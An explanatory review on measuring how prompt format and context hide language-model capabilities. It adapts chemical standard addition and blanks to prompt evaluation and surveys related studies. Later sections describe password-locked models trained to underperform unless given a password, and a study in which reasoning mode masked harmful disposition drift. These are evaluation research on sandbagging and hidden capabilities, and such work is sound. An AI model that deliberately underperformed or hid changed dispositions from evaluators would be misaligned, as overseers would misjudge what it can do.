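# Measuring how much a prompt's format or context hides what a language model can do

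## What it means for a prompt to hide a capability

A language model is a program that continues text. Researchers test one by giving it a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers, and reporting the share it gets right. That share depends on the model, the prompt (everything the model reads before it answers), and the rule for deciding what counts as right. So a low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that it can but the prompt kept it from doing so. Measuring how much the prompt affected the score is harder than it looks.

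In one question from GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems, Mimi picks up two dozen seashells, Kyle finds twice as many, and Leigh takes a third of Kyle's. The scorer looks for Leigh's total in the form "#### 16". Erkan's blog post *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, on a paper of the same name, illustrates how the question is handled by a base model, which has had its main training on text but no later tuning to follow instructions. The model correctly works out 24, then 48, then 16, but it never writes the four hash signs. It repeats the question, answers 8 this time, and keeps looping, and it scores zero. Most human markers would probably give credit for the 16, though one who accepted only final answers could reasonably refuse because of the later 8.

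### Terms

The *score* is the share of questions that the scorer marks right under one prompt. *Format* is the prompt's layout, labels, separators and required answer form, as distinct from its meaning. *Context* is whatever the model reads besides the question and its instructions, such as documents or earlier turns of a conversation. *Elicitation* is any effort to bring out a capability, such as better wording, worked examples, tools, more attempts or further training. *Latent capability* is what the model can do under the best elicitation within a stated budget. *Suppression* is the gap between latent capability and the score under a given prompt.

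In practice, nobody knows the best elicitation, so each study picks a *reference condition*, a particular prompt, tuning or training whose score stands in for the latent capability. This choice affects how a gap in scores can be interpreted. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tests models on stories in which one character holds a false belief, a second character knows the truth, and the model must state what the second thinks the first believes. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, got 9% right when it had to complete the text, while the instruction-tuned version of the same size got 94%. Yet base models of 7 and 14 billion parameters could also reach the ceiling when the prompt supplied more explicit structure. Measured against that structured prompt, plain text completion hid nearly the whole capability. The gap between the base model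 and the tuned model is 85 points, but the tuning may have taught some of that skill.

For models that handle images as well as text, *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) defines "natural capability" as performance when the evaluator supplies none of a task's prerequisites, and "intrinsic capability" as performance when the evaluator supplies them correctly. The difference between the two is the amount of suppression, with intrinsic capability as the reference condition.

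### Points and logits

Suppression needs a scale as well. Percentages have a floor and a ceiling, so a model at 97% can gain three points at most, and equal steps in points need not be equally hard to make. A common alternative is the *logit*, the logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

At 60% the odds of a right answer are 1.5 to 1 and the logit is 0.41. At 50% the logit is zero, and it runs off to infinity in both directions as the score nears 0% or 100%. Two falls in score come out in opposite order depending on which scale one reads:

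| Fall in score | In points | Share of right answers lost | In logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 20 | 33% | 0.81 |
| 97% to 90% | 7 | 7% | 1.28 |

Which scale is better depends on how the loss occurs. If a scorer overlooks one right answer in three, whatever the question, a score of 60% becomes 40% and a score of 97% becomes about 65%. The natural description is that both models lose the same share of their score, since in logits the same fault produces a much larger drop for the stronger model. If instead the prompt makes every question a bit harder, a constant shift in logits may describe the loss better. Whether separate losses add up on any of these scales needs to be tested.

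The logit is more sensitive to single answers when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. On a test of 100 questions, going from 60 right to 61 adds 0.04 logits, while going from 97 to 98 adds 0.42, about ten times as much. A lucky answer can therefore shift a high score considerably, so the 1.28 in the table is less reliable than its size suggests unless the test is long.

### Why a capability needs a budget

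Without a limit on elicitation, the definition of latent capability excludes almost nothing. Almost any model will output 16 if the prompt contains the words "the answer is 16", and enough further training will teach arithmetic to a model that had no such ability. A usable limit therefore sets how many attempts, how much computation and how much training the evaluator may use, and it forbids giving the model the answers.

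The number of attempts alone can change the result greatly. A model that gets a question right 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries. Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in k tries pass@k. Even a long run of failures doesn't rule out occasional success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calculates that zero successes in 128 attempts shows only that the true success rate is below about 2.3%, with 95% confidence. But guessing can also produce a high pass@k. A model that picks at random among four options has a 94% chance of hitting the right one within ten tries, even though it has no capability to answer the question.

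Evaluators should treat a result as a lower bound on what a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger token budgets and repeated submissions, but ran them all in one simple scaffold (the software that feeds a model its inputs and runs its tools). It describes its results as a conservative lower bound because more elaborate methods might get better results from the same models.

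The deeper difficulty is that evaluators only ever observe scores. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) borrows a model from educational testing that makes this plain. A test-taker who has the skills for a question still gets it wrong with some probability s, a slip, and one who lacks them still gets it right with some probability g, a guess. If the model has the skills for a fraction m of the questions, and s and g are the same throughout, the expected score is

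score = m(1 − s) + (1 − m)g

A model's score is one observed number that depends on three unknowns: the share of questions the model can do, the share of those it loses to the prompt, and the rate g at which it guesses the others correctly. With five options per question, random guessing gives g = 0.2. A score of 60% then fits a model that can do half the questions and loses none of them to the prompt (0.5 + 0.1 from guessing). It fits equally well a model that can do 80% of the questions and loses three in ten of those to the prompt (0.56 + 0.04 from guessing). Asking more questions of the same kind would measure the score more precisely but would not distinguish these cases.

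A capability can also be defined by what is inside the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a definition on which a model has the capability of addition if any circuit within it can add, even if that circuit is never active. This definition doesn't depend on an elicitation budget, but applying it requires finding the circuit, and most benchmark questions draw on much more than addition. Evaluators can usually apply the behavioural definition instead.

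### What can pull a score down

At least five causes can open the gap, and they need different repairs.

The scorer may miss a right answer, as happened with the seashells. Erkan gives a simpler example, in which a model writes "It is Berlin" but the scorer accepts only "#### Berlin". Strong models are affected too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. The grading rejected "96.12" because the listed answer was "96.124991…", some tasks were ambiguous, and others were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs to the test and a switch to a less constrained scaffold, the score was 95%. Some of that 53-point gain seems to have come from the scaffold, since a note on the leaderboard of Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* credits it with a drastic improvement and mentions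 only "a few grading errors" in addition.

A required format can also make the answers themselves less accurate, and fixing the scorer doesn't help then. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied details such as separators and capital letters while keeping the meaning fixed, and found accuracy differences of up to 76 points in LLaMA-2-13B, an open model of that year. Their default measure ranks the valid options by the probability the model gives each, so the model doesn't have to write its answer in any particular form. A scorer that overlooks badly phrased answers therefore can't explain a difference on that measure.

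A prompt's wording can also mislead the model about what the task requires. Anthropic reports that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found tasks that told agents to reach a stated threshold but were graded on whether they exceeded it. Models that followed the instruction lost marks. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model fails a task on all 100 tries, the task is more often broken than the model incapable. Such a result is a good reason to check the task, but it isn't evidence of capability on its own, because some tasks are too hard for the model.

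Context may interfere, so a model might do worse on the same seashell question after forty pages of an unrelated contract. Finally, someone may have trained the model to underperform, or the prompt may tell it to. Researchers train models to underperform when they build password-locked models, which show a capability only when the prompt contains a chosen string. Unlike the other causes, this last cause may remain even when the question is better written.

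Several of these can operate at once, and a single failure rarely shows which ones are responsible. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that searches a 3D space for a reward and doesn't find it. The agent may lack memory, navigation skill, or the understanding that a hidden object still exists. Distinguishing these explanations requires looking at the pattern of its results across tasks with different requirements.

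### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and lists prompt format, context length and output constraints among the things that affect performance. A model's score can overstate its capability as well as understate it, and a method designed only to detect hidden ability will tend to find it. As an example of overstatement, *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites the language model BERT, which did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another partly by checking whether they shared words.

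Small children may fail a test even when they have the ability it measures, because they misunderstand the question or can't hold all of it in memory. Developmental psychologists call these extra burdens task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this idea to language models and predicted that task demands would hurt weaker models more than stronger ones.

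They tested 13 base models from five families, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, on a more and a less demanding version of each task. Two of the tasks were number-pattern puzzles and trick questions, such as one where a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. For these, the demanding version required the model to write out the answer, while the easier one compared the probabilities it gave to fixed options. The other two tasks were predicting the last word of a passage and telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For these, the demanding version asked the model an explicit question ("Which of the following two sentences is more grammatically correct"), while the easier one measured the probability the model gave to the word or the sentence.

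Models generally scored lower on the demanding versions, and the gap tended to narrow as models grew. Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds for every domain except word prediction, where they used log probability. This was a good choice because a gap in percentage points shrinks automatically as both scores approach 100%. The interaction between model size and method was significant for the number puzzles (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, barely, grammaticality (p = 0.046), but not for the trick questions. Hu and Frank also tested ten snapshots from the training of one model, OLMo 7B, on number puzzles and word prediction. Similarly, success appeared earlier in training under the less demanding method.

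This is decent evidence that a demanding test can understate small models' abilities, though it has weaknesses. The gap narrowed little in the Pythia family. Pythia and OLMo models of every size scored near chance when asked directly about grammaticality, which leaves little room for a trend. Each explicit question had only one wording. Hu and Frank also acknowledge that they define task demands informally, calling them low when a test resembled the model's training objective or restricted the possible answers.

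Later work suggests that reading off probabilities doesn't always get closer to a model's competence. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 instruction-tuned models on pairs like "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" and "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY", where the right stress depends on the background. Small models again did better on probabilities, but the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when asked to choose, with accuracy up to 95.3%. Pasternak argues that models seldom produce capitals or boldface unprompted, which makes the probabilities of sentences containing them less reliable. When he marked the stress with random symbols instead, the probability method lost more accuracy than the forced choice, consistent with this explanation.

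*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports lower accuracy from direct probabilities in nearly all its comparisons, which test inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all". But it measures accuracy as the share of "true" responses, so a bias towards "true" would raise the score. Pasternak's result is stronger. He suggests that there may be no single true indicator of a capability, and that probabilities may test something like production while questions test something like comprehension. No method can therefore be the default reference condition for measuring suppression, and an evaluator has to try several on the model being tested.

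All methods of estimating suppression change something and measure how the score changes. Some add something known, such as a hint whose value has been measured or a capability that researchers have hidden in the model themselves, and check how much of it the score recovers. Others compare prompts. For example, *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues) estimates the distribution of a model's performance over many versions of a prompt. The rest optimise the input or the weights. These range from full retraining to training just ten small vectors and placing them in front of the text, as Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) do in the paper that the seashell example comes from.

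## Calibration against known additions

Chemists often have to measure one substance, the *analyte*, in a sample that contains many others, the *matrix*. When an instrument measures silver in photographic waste, for example, its signal depends on the amount of silver and on whatever else is dissolved with it. IUPAC's standard dictionary of chemical terms defines the *matrix effect* as the combined effect on the measurement of everything in the sample except the analyte. *Standard addition* corrects for one kind of matrix effect. The chemist adds known amounts of the analyte to the sample itself and measures how much the signal grows.

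The German mining chemist Hans Hohn described a version of the standard addition method in 1937, though NIST's *Optimization of the Standard Addition Method (SAM) Using Monte Carlo Simulation* credits oceanographers who measured strontium in seawater in 1955. A prompt can affect a model's score much as the rest of a chemical sample affects the signal from the substance being measured, so an evaluator could try the same correction.

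### How standard addition works

Suppose a chemist divides a sample into four equal portions and adds 0, 1, 2 and 3 units of analyte to them. The instrument reads 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. Each added unit raises the signal by 0.10, so if the analyte that was there from the start responds in the same way, the first reading of 0.20 must come from 2.0 units. Gössler, Hofer and Goessler (2026), in *Deriving the Variance-Minimizing Design for Standard Addition via c-Optimality*, write the assumed relation, leaving out measurement error, as

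signal = slope × (original amount + added amount)

The line's intercept is the signal with nothing added, which equals the slope times the original amount. Dividing the intercept by the slope therefore gives the original amount, here 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.0.

A chemist who skipped the additions would calibrate the instrument on analyte dissolved in clean solvent. If each unit gives 0.16 there, the chemist would calculate 0.20 / 0.16 = 1.25 units from the reading of 0.20, when the true amount is 2.0. The University of Tartu's teaching slides, *evaluating matrix effect*, express the size of the matrix effect as the slope in the matrix divided by the slope in solvent. Here that is 0.10 / 0.16, or 62.5%, so the matrix removes 37.5% of the signal.

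This works because the matrix weakens the signal from old and added analyte by the same factor. Chemists call this a *proportional* or rotational effect because it tilts the calibration line. An *offset*, or translational effect, moves the whole line up or down. Suppose another substance in the waste adds 0.05 to the reading from every portion. The readings become 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. The slope is still 0.10, but the method now gives 2.5 units instead of 2.0. More additions don't help, because every reading includes the same 0.05. Ellison and Thompson (2008), in *Standard additions*, call this the method's most important limitation, and IUPAC's *measurement procedure with standard addition* describes the result as unbiased only for a multiplicative effect.

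To remove an offset, chemists measure a *blank* and subtract its reading from every other reading. IUPAC's entry *blank material* describes it as material containing none of the analyte or as little as possible. If the blank reads 0.05, subtracting 0.05 from each reading corrects the error. But the blank has to contain whatever causes the offset. Pure solvent would read zero in this example, so subtracting its reading would leave the error in place. IUPAC's entry *additive matrix effect* lists a missing or flawed blank correction among the causes of an offset.

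The Royal Society of Chemistry's Analytical Methods Committee considers one level of addition enough for routine work (*Standard additions*, 2009), although textbooks usually show several, as in the example. It recommends adding as much as the instrument's linear range allows, ideally at least five times the original amount. Gössler and colleagues also find that a single added level gives the most precise estimate, whether the measurement error stays constant or grows with concentration. However, a single added level gives only two points, one with the addition and one without, and two points can't reveal a curve. The committee accepts this because a laboratory should already have checked that its method is linear. Nobody has done that check for prompts in general, so an evaluator would do better to start with several levels.

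### From samples to prompts

No published study appears to apply standard addition to prompts by name. What follows is a proposal, and the quantities correspond like this:

| Chemistry | Language model |
|---|---|
| Amount of analyte in the sample | Share of the questions the model can do |
| Signal | Score |
| Matrix | Prompt |
| Added analyte | Facts or skills the evaluator knows the model has |
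| Blank | Questions whose answers the model can't know |

An evaluator who can train the model could write several hundred invented facts, such as the birthplace of a botanist who never existed, and turn each into a four-option question. She would train the model on a random half of them until it answered those questions reliably under a simple reference prompt. She would then test it on the trained half, the untrained half and an ordinary benchmark, using the prompt whose effect she wants to measure.

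The unplanted questions serve as the blank. The model was never exposed to the facts they test, so it should answer about a quarter of the questions correctly by guessing. That 0.25 is an offset, because guessing raises the score without knowledge of the facts.

Suppose the planted questions score 0.70. The model knows all of these facts, but under this prompt it retrieves only a fraction of them, the *recovery*, and guesses the rest. So

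0.70 = recovery + (1 − recovery) × 0.25

which gives a recovery of (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. The prompt hides 40% of what the model knows.

The model scores 0.475 on the ordinary questions. By the same arithmetic, it retrieves the answers to (0.475 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.30 of them. If the prompt hides ordinary knowledge at the same rate as planted knowledge, the model retrieves 60% of the answers it knows, so it knows 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50 of them. With nothing hidden, it would score 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.625. The suppression is therefore 15 percentage points, or 0.61 logits, relative to the reference prompt, under which the model retrieved all the planted facts.

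The calculation reduces to one line:

share known = (ordinary score − blank score) / (planted score − blank score)

Here that is 0.225 / 0.45 = 0.50, which is the chemist's intercept, minus the blank, divided by the slope. The score is 0.45 higher on a test where the model has the knowledge to answer every question than on one where it has the knowledge to answer none, and the ordinary benchmark score is halfway between the two. Unlike a chemist, who can't tell old silver from added silver and has to infer the old amount from the total, an evaluator knows which questions she planted and can score them separately. Her answer then falls between two measured points, so she avoids the extrapolation that NIST names as one of the largest sources of uncertainty. This method is closer to what chemists call matrix-matched calibration, in which they prepare the standards in the same kind of matrix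 as the sample.

The formula also gives the same share known whether the model guesses or answers wrongly when the prompt hides an answer. If it always answers wrongly, a planted score of 0.70 means that it loses 30% of what it knows instead of 40%. But the same loss applies to the ordinary questions, so the share known is still 0.50. Planted questions also help with the ambiguity in the previous section, where a score of 60% fitted two different models. The model that lost nothing to the prompt would score 100% on planted questions, and the one that lost three in ten of the answers it knew would score 70%.

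Recovery doesn't show why answers go missing, though. The Tartu slides distinguish analyte that the chemist loses while preparing the sample from signal that the matrix suppresses, and multiply the fractions that remain after each loss to get an overall efficiency. Similarly, a planted question can fail because the model didn't produce the answer or because the scorer didn't recognise it. Marking the planted answers by hand would distinguish these two cases.

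Two published methods come close to this procedure but lack a known addition. One of them, *Enhancing LLM Evaluations* (2024), adds known amounts of interference instead. It replaces each character of a question's background text with some probability and plots the score as that probability rises from 0 to 1. This changes the matrix (the background text) but not the analyte (the model's knowledge). The curve shows how well a model copes with damaged text, but it can't be used to work out what share of the model's knowledge the undamaged prompt was already hiding.

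The other, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), uses "recovery" to mean the gain from an instruction. It tested whether models can listen to someone's troubles without offering advice. When the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads first) told GPT-5 to reflect and validate instead of advising, its score from an AI judge rose from 5.91 to 9.32. This is good evidence that GPT-5 could withhold advice but didn't by default. The older GPT-4o gained even more, though, rising from 4.13 to 8.33, so the gain partly reflects how strongly the instruction pushes any model towards the behaviour that the judge rewards. Without a known quantity for comparison, GPT-5's 3.4-point gain can't be converted into the percentage of its ability that was hidden.

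### What the correction assumes

The correction assumes that the prompt suppresses planted and native knowledge equally, and most of the doubt is about whether it does. A model may have seen a native fact a handful of times in different wordings over months of training, and the planted one two hundred times in the same sentence last week. If that repetition makes the planted fact easier to retrieve, the measured recovery will be too high and the estimated share of answers the model knows will be too low. Suppose the prompt in the example lets the model retrieve 45% of its native knowledge and 60% of its planted knowledge. The model then knows two thirds of the ordinary answers (0.30 / 0.45), but the correction still gives half (0.30 / 0.60). If the prompt suppresses planted facts more than native ones, the correction overestimates what the model knows.

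There is no complete test of this assumption, but an evaluator can make it more plausible. She can plant facts with different numbers of repetitions and see whether recovery changes. If recovery is 0.60 after both ten and a hundred repetitions, the strength of the memory probably matters little for this prompt. She can also match the planted questions to the benchmark in subject, length and difficulty. Skills are harder to match than facts. Correcting a mathematics score requires a planted skill that uses the same steps as the native one, and training a model to recite new theorems doesn't necessarily teach it to prove theorems.

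The model must also know all the planted facts the evaluator believes it knows. If it retained only 90% of them after training, the true recovery is about 0.67 and the true share known is 0.45, so the correction makes the estimate too high. The evaluator can detect this by testing the planted facts under the reference prompt, provided they don't count lucky guesses as knowledge.

Guessing rates can also differ between the sets. On real questions, a model that doesn't know the answer may still rule out one implausible option, which raises its chance of guessing correctly from a quarter to a third. Invented facts offer no such clue, so the blank would stay at 0.25. In the worked example, this alone would lower the true share known from 0.50 to about 0.35. Evaluators could reduce the problem by writing wrong options that are equally plausible in both sets, but the options in a published benchmark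 are fixed.

Adding the facts should leave the model otherwise unchanged, just as a chemist adds a small volume of concentrated solution to avoid altering the rest of the sample. Training on invented facts in a question-and-answer layout may also teach the model the layout, which would remove some of the suppression the evaluator wants to measure. She can check for this by running the ordinary benchmark under the same prompt before and after the training. If the score changes by more than chance would explain, the training has affected more than the added facts.

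And the prompt has to hide the same fraction whatever the amount, which is the assumption of linearity that a later section tests.

Sampling error matters too, since the estimate is a ratio. With 200 planted questions, 400 ordinary ones and a guessing rate fixed at 0.25, the share known in the example is 0.50, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.63. If the prompt hid so much that the planted questions scored only 0.31, their lead over guessing would be 0.06, less than twice its standard error of 0.033, and the ratio would be almost useless. Weak signals cause the same trouble in chemistry, where the Analytical Methods Committee warns of poor results unless the sample contains about four times the smallest amount the instrument can detect. The correction therefore works least well when suppression is most severe, which is when an evaluator would most want it. A result above 1, which happens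 whenever ordinary questions outscore planted ones, is at least recognizable as an error or a failed assumption.

Outside evaluators usually can't train the models they test. They could instead use facts that the model already recalls reliably under many prompts, but those tend to be the easiest, and a model that can still recall the capital of France under a given prompt may fail to recall the boiling point of bromine, even though it knows both. Other sources of known quantities are password-locked models and facts that researchers plant in long texts, which later sections cover.

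### Spiking the training data

The closest published method corrects scores that are too high. Benchmark questions often leak into training data, and a model that has memorised a question can answer it correctly without having the skill it tests. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers deliberately add some test questions to the training data at known rates. Developers can then use these questions to measure how memorisation affects that particular model and estimate how much the leaked questions have inflated its score.

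To test this, Wei and colleagues needed models whose uncontaminated score was known. They used a pair of Hubble models with 8 billion parameters each. Both were trained on the same text, except that one model's text also had questions from five benchmarks inserted, each randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The clean model's score on a set of questions shows what the contaminated model would have scored without the inserted questions. They set aside about half the questions for calibration, then repeatedly drew tests of 500 questions from the rest, with 30% of each test contaminated.

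They compared four estimators. The naive one just reports the score. Inverse propensity weighting gives each question less weight the more likely it is that the model memorised it. Imputation ignores the model's results and averages the predicted chances that an uncontaminated model would answer correctly. The combined estimator mixes the two sources question by question:

estimate for one question = P(memorised) × P(clean model correct) + (1 − P(memorised)) × observed result

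Averaging this over the test gives the corrected score. P(memorised) comes from how probable the model finds the question's text, since a memorised text looks unusually familiar, and P(clean model correct) comes from how a different language model does on the same question. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, the typical errors (root mean squares, in percentage points) were:

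| Estimator | Random questions, 16 copies | Random questions, 64 or 256 copies | Easy questions, 64 or 256 copies | Hard questions, 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Imputation | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

The combined estimator removes most of the error when contamination is random, but every estimator is still at least 10 points off when contamination affects the hard questions. For example, if a model gets 60% of 350 clean questions right and has memorised the other 150, its raw score on the full test is 72%. Dropping the memorised questions gives 60%, which is correct if they were typical. But if they were hard, and the model would have got only 20% of them right without memorising them, the true score is 48% and the corrected score is 12 points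 too high. If the memorised questions were easy, the model would have got most of them right anyway, so the raw score is nearly accurate and all three corrections in the table make it worse.

When contamination was heavy, about 10 spiked questions were enough to fit the two-parameter curve that turns a familiarity measure into a probability. In that case, a curve fitted on spiked Wikipedia passages also worked about as well as one fitted on the benchmark itself. But when the training data held only one copy of a question, the familiarity measures distinguished memorised from clean questions little better than chance. Predicting what a clean model would have answered takes several hundred spiked questions. The Hubble experiment contains only exact copies, while real leaks often include paraphrases.

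Wei and colleagues remove points that the model didn't earn, but correcting a suppressed score means restoring points that the prompt concealed. Their spikes also calibrate a detector of memorised questions instead of measuring how much of a known quantity survives. Their random assignment is still useful here. Because the questions added to training were chosen at random, the spiked and unspiked ones differ in no other systematic way, and the evaluator with her invented botanists should choose which facts to plant at random too. The failure on hard questions is also relevant, because if a prompt hides hard material more than easy material, planted facts that are all easy will give a recovery that is too high for the rest of the benchmark.

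### Null tests and known doses

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) uses two checks to see whether tests of a model's tendencies can be trusted. These tendencies include whether the model turns down chances to expand its own resources. A *null test* compares two samples of answers from the same model, so the true difference is zero. A *positive control* is a model that the experimenter has deliberately changed, so if a test finds no change, the test must be at fault.

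Kaplan produced the change by training models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers, which he calls the dose, from 0% to 100%. The reference was the same model trained on correct answers only, because further training can alter behaviour whatever its content. The self-interest test had 180 questions in 30 groups of paraphrases. In the null test on these questions, the 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 model versions, as chance predicts. On the same test, the full dose lowered the share of acceptable answers from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, by 12 percentage points.

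Qwen3.5-9B can write out reasoning before it answers, and the experimenter can switch that off. The same trained models gave very different readings in the two settings:

| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

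With reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful answers looked almost the same as one trained on none. But its internal activity changed steadily with the share of harmful training answers, in line with the answers it gave when reasoning was off. Part of the hiding doesn't depend on what the model reasons about. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with meaningless text, the text seemed to hide roughly half as much as real reasoning did, though he considers that estimate less certain.

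The table shows why it is risky to correct a score with a single known addition. At the full dose, the change is 42.9 points with reasoning off, the reference condition, and 12.1 points with reasoning on, a recovery of 28%. Dividing the reading of 1.2 at the 75% dose by that recovery rate gives a corrected change of about 4 points, but the reference shows 30. Kaplan's interval for the small reading runs from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 1.4, and even the larger fall would correct to only about 11. The hiding here isn't proportional to the change, which a single control at the top of the range could not have revealed. These results are tendencies in one small model, not scores on a test of ability, but they are a strong reason to use several doses.

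An evaluator who reports that a prompt hides nothing should also report the smallest change the test could reliably detect, because a test of 50 questions could easily miss a suppression of 10 points. Kaplan reports the smallest change that his instrument would detect 80% of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. For the comparison at the 75% dose with reasoning on, this was 3.2 points, and halving it would take four times as many groups of questions.

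### A question with no content as a blank

The blank in the worked example measured how often the model guesses right. A different kind of blank measures which answer the prompt makes the model favour. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, a prompt containing two labelled film reviews, one negative and one positive, followed by "N/A" in place of a third review to label. A neutral model would have given each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

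That preference comes from the prompt and the model's biases, since there is no review to judge. Zhao and colleagues trace it to the model's tendency to favour labels that occur often in the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. Their correction divides each label's probability by its probability when the input is "N/A". Suppose the model gives a real review 60% Positive and 40% Negative. The corrected values are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to Negative. A review now needs a Positive probability above 61.8%, instead of 50%, to count as positive.

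Calibration can reveal ability that the raw score hides. With one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, GPT-3 favoured "Positive" so strongly that it mislabelled many negative reviews. It still ranked the reviews well, and raising the threshold for "Positive" to 68% would have given 94% accuracy. Across tasks and prompts, the "N/A" correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made accuracy depend less on the choice of prompt. Zhao and colleagues compare the procedure to zeroing a scale or voltmeter before use.

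The "N/A" input closely resembles a chemical blank. In IUPAC's *blank correction*, a chemist can subtract the blank reading or, for measurements of transmitted light, divide by it. Zhao and colleagues tried both. The two versions set the same threshold when there are two labels whose probabilities sum to one. They differ when there are more possible answers, and subtraction worked better for tasks where the model wrote its answer freely. But either correction removes only the preference for particular answers. If a confusing prompt stops the model from using the review at all, the model may still give each label exactly 50% on "N/A", and the correction won't restore the lost ability. Detecting this failure requires reviews the model is known to judge correctly, so the planted questions are still needed.

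A blank input such as "N/A", used to measure a model's bias, can itself introduce bias. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested this on tasks where the model must decide whether one sentence answers or follows from another. When "N/A" replaced both sentences, the model tended to say that it does, apparently because the two texts were identical. Correcting for that tendency introduced a new bias. Replacing "N/A" with random words from the task also failed on one such test.

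Their alternative needs no blank input. It averages the model's probabilities for each answer over a batch of real questions and treats that average as the bias from the prompt. On PaLM 2, a Google model family, this gave better average accuracy than the earlier corrections over 13 classification tasks. But if 80% of the reviews in a batch are positive, the average for "positive" will be high partly because the model is classifying them correctly, and the correction will subtract some of that along with the bias. The same error occurs in a laboratory when a blank contains analyte. An evaluator who knows the true mix of answers can choose a balanced batch, but someone using the method on unlabelled data has no direct way to tell whether a high average comes from a biased prompt or a mostly positive batch.

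## Models trained to hide a capability

Researchers can also create a known quantity by hiding one. They take a model that can do a task and train it to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Since they know the password, they can measure both what the model normally shows and what it can do. They then try to bring the ability back without the password, through better prompts, further training or changes to the model's internals, and calculate how much of the gap each method closes:

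recovery = (elicited score − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

Suppose a model scores 10% without the password and 60% with it, and adding worked examples to the prompt raises the score without the password to 50%. Recovery is then (50 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.8. Here, recovery measures an elicitation method by the fraction of a hidden ability it brings back, whereas with the invented botanists it was the fraction of planted knowledge that survived a prompt.

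The fraction can mislead on multiple-choice tests. Some locks train the model to answer wrongly, which pushes the locked score below chance. In the example, a method that only made the model pick at random among four options would score 25%, giving a recovery of 0.3. However, a score far below chance suggests that the model has some way of recognising the right answer, because it can hardly avoid it that consistently otherwise.

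### The first password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) introduced the method. Under the paper's definition, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Pasting a French-English dictionary into a test of French vocabulary, for example, doesn't count as reasonable.

For most tasks, the researchers first fine-tuned a model of about 7 billion parameters to do the task well, then fine-tuned a much weaker model, Pythia-1B, to imitate it. They trained the locked model on answers from both, using the strong model's answer when the password surrounded the question and the weak model's answer when the password was missing. Without the password, the locked model's answers therefore resemble a less capable model's best attempts.

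The tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and MMLU. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a full solution and is easier to memorise. Fine-tuning never raised accuracy on the code explanations to the level the model reached with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning had made the unlocked model better than the demonstrations they used to unlock it.

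Unlocking one subject usually unlocked the others. In mathematics, 512 demonstrations from one category of problems worked about as well as 512 from the whole range. This held even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. Transfer between MMLU subjects was less consistent. But demonstrations from a subject the lock had never covered weren't very effective, so an evaluator has to guess roughly what kind of task the model is hiding.

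Weak demonstrations were a more serious problem. When the solutions came from Llama 7B, a less capable model, accuracy often stayed well below the unlocked level however many solutions Greenblatt and colleagues used. Evaluators would face this problem with a model whose hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations. Evaluators who can still recognise a correct answer can instead reward the model's successful attempts. This closed most of the gap in programming and code explanation but worked poorly in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B and produced almost no correct answers to reward.

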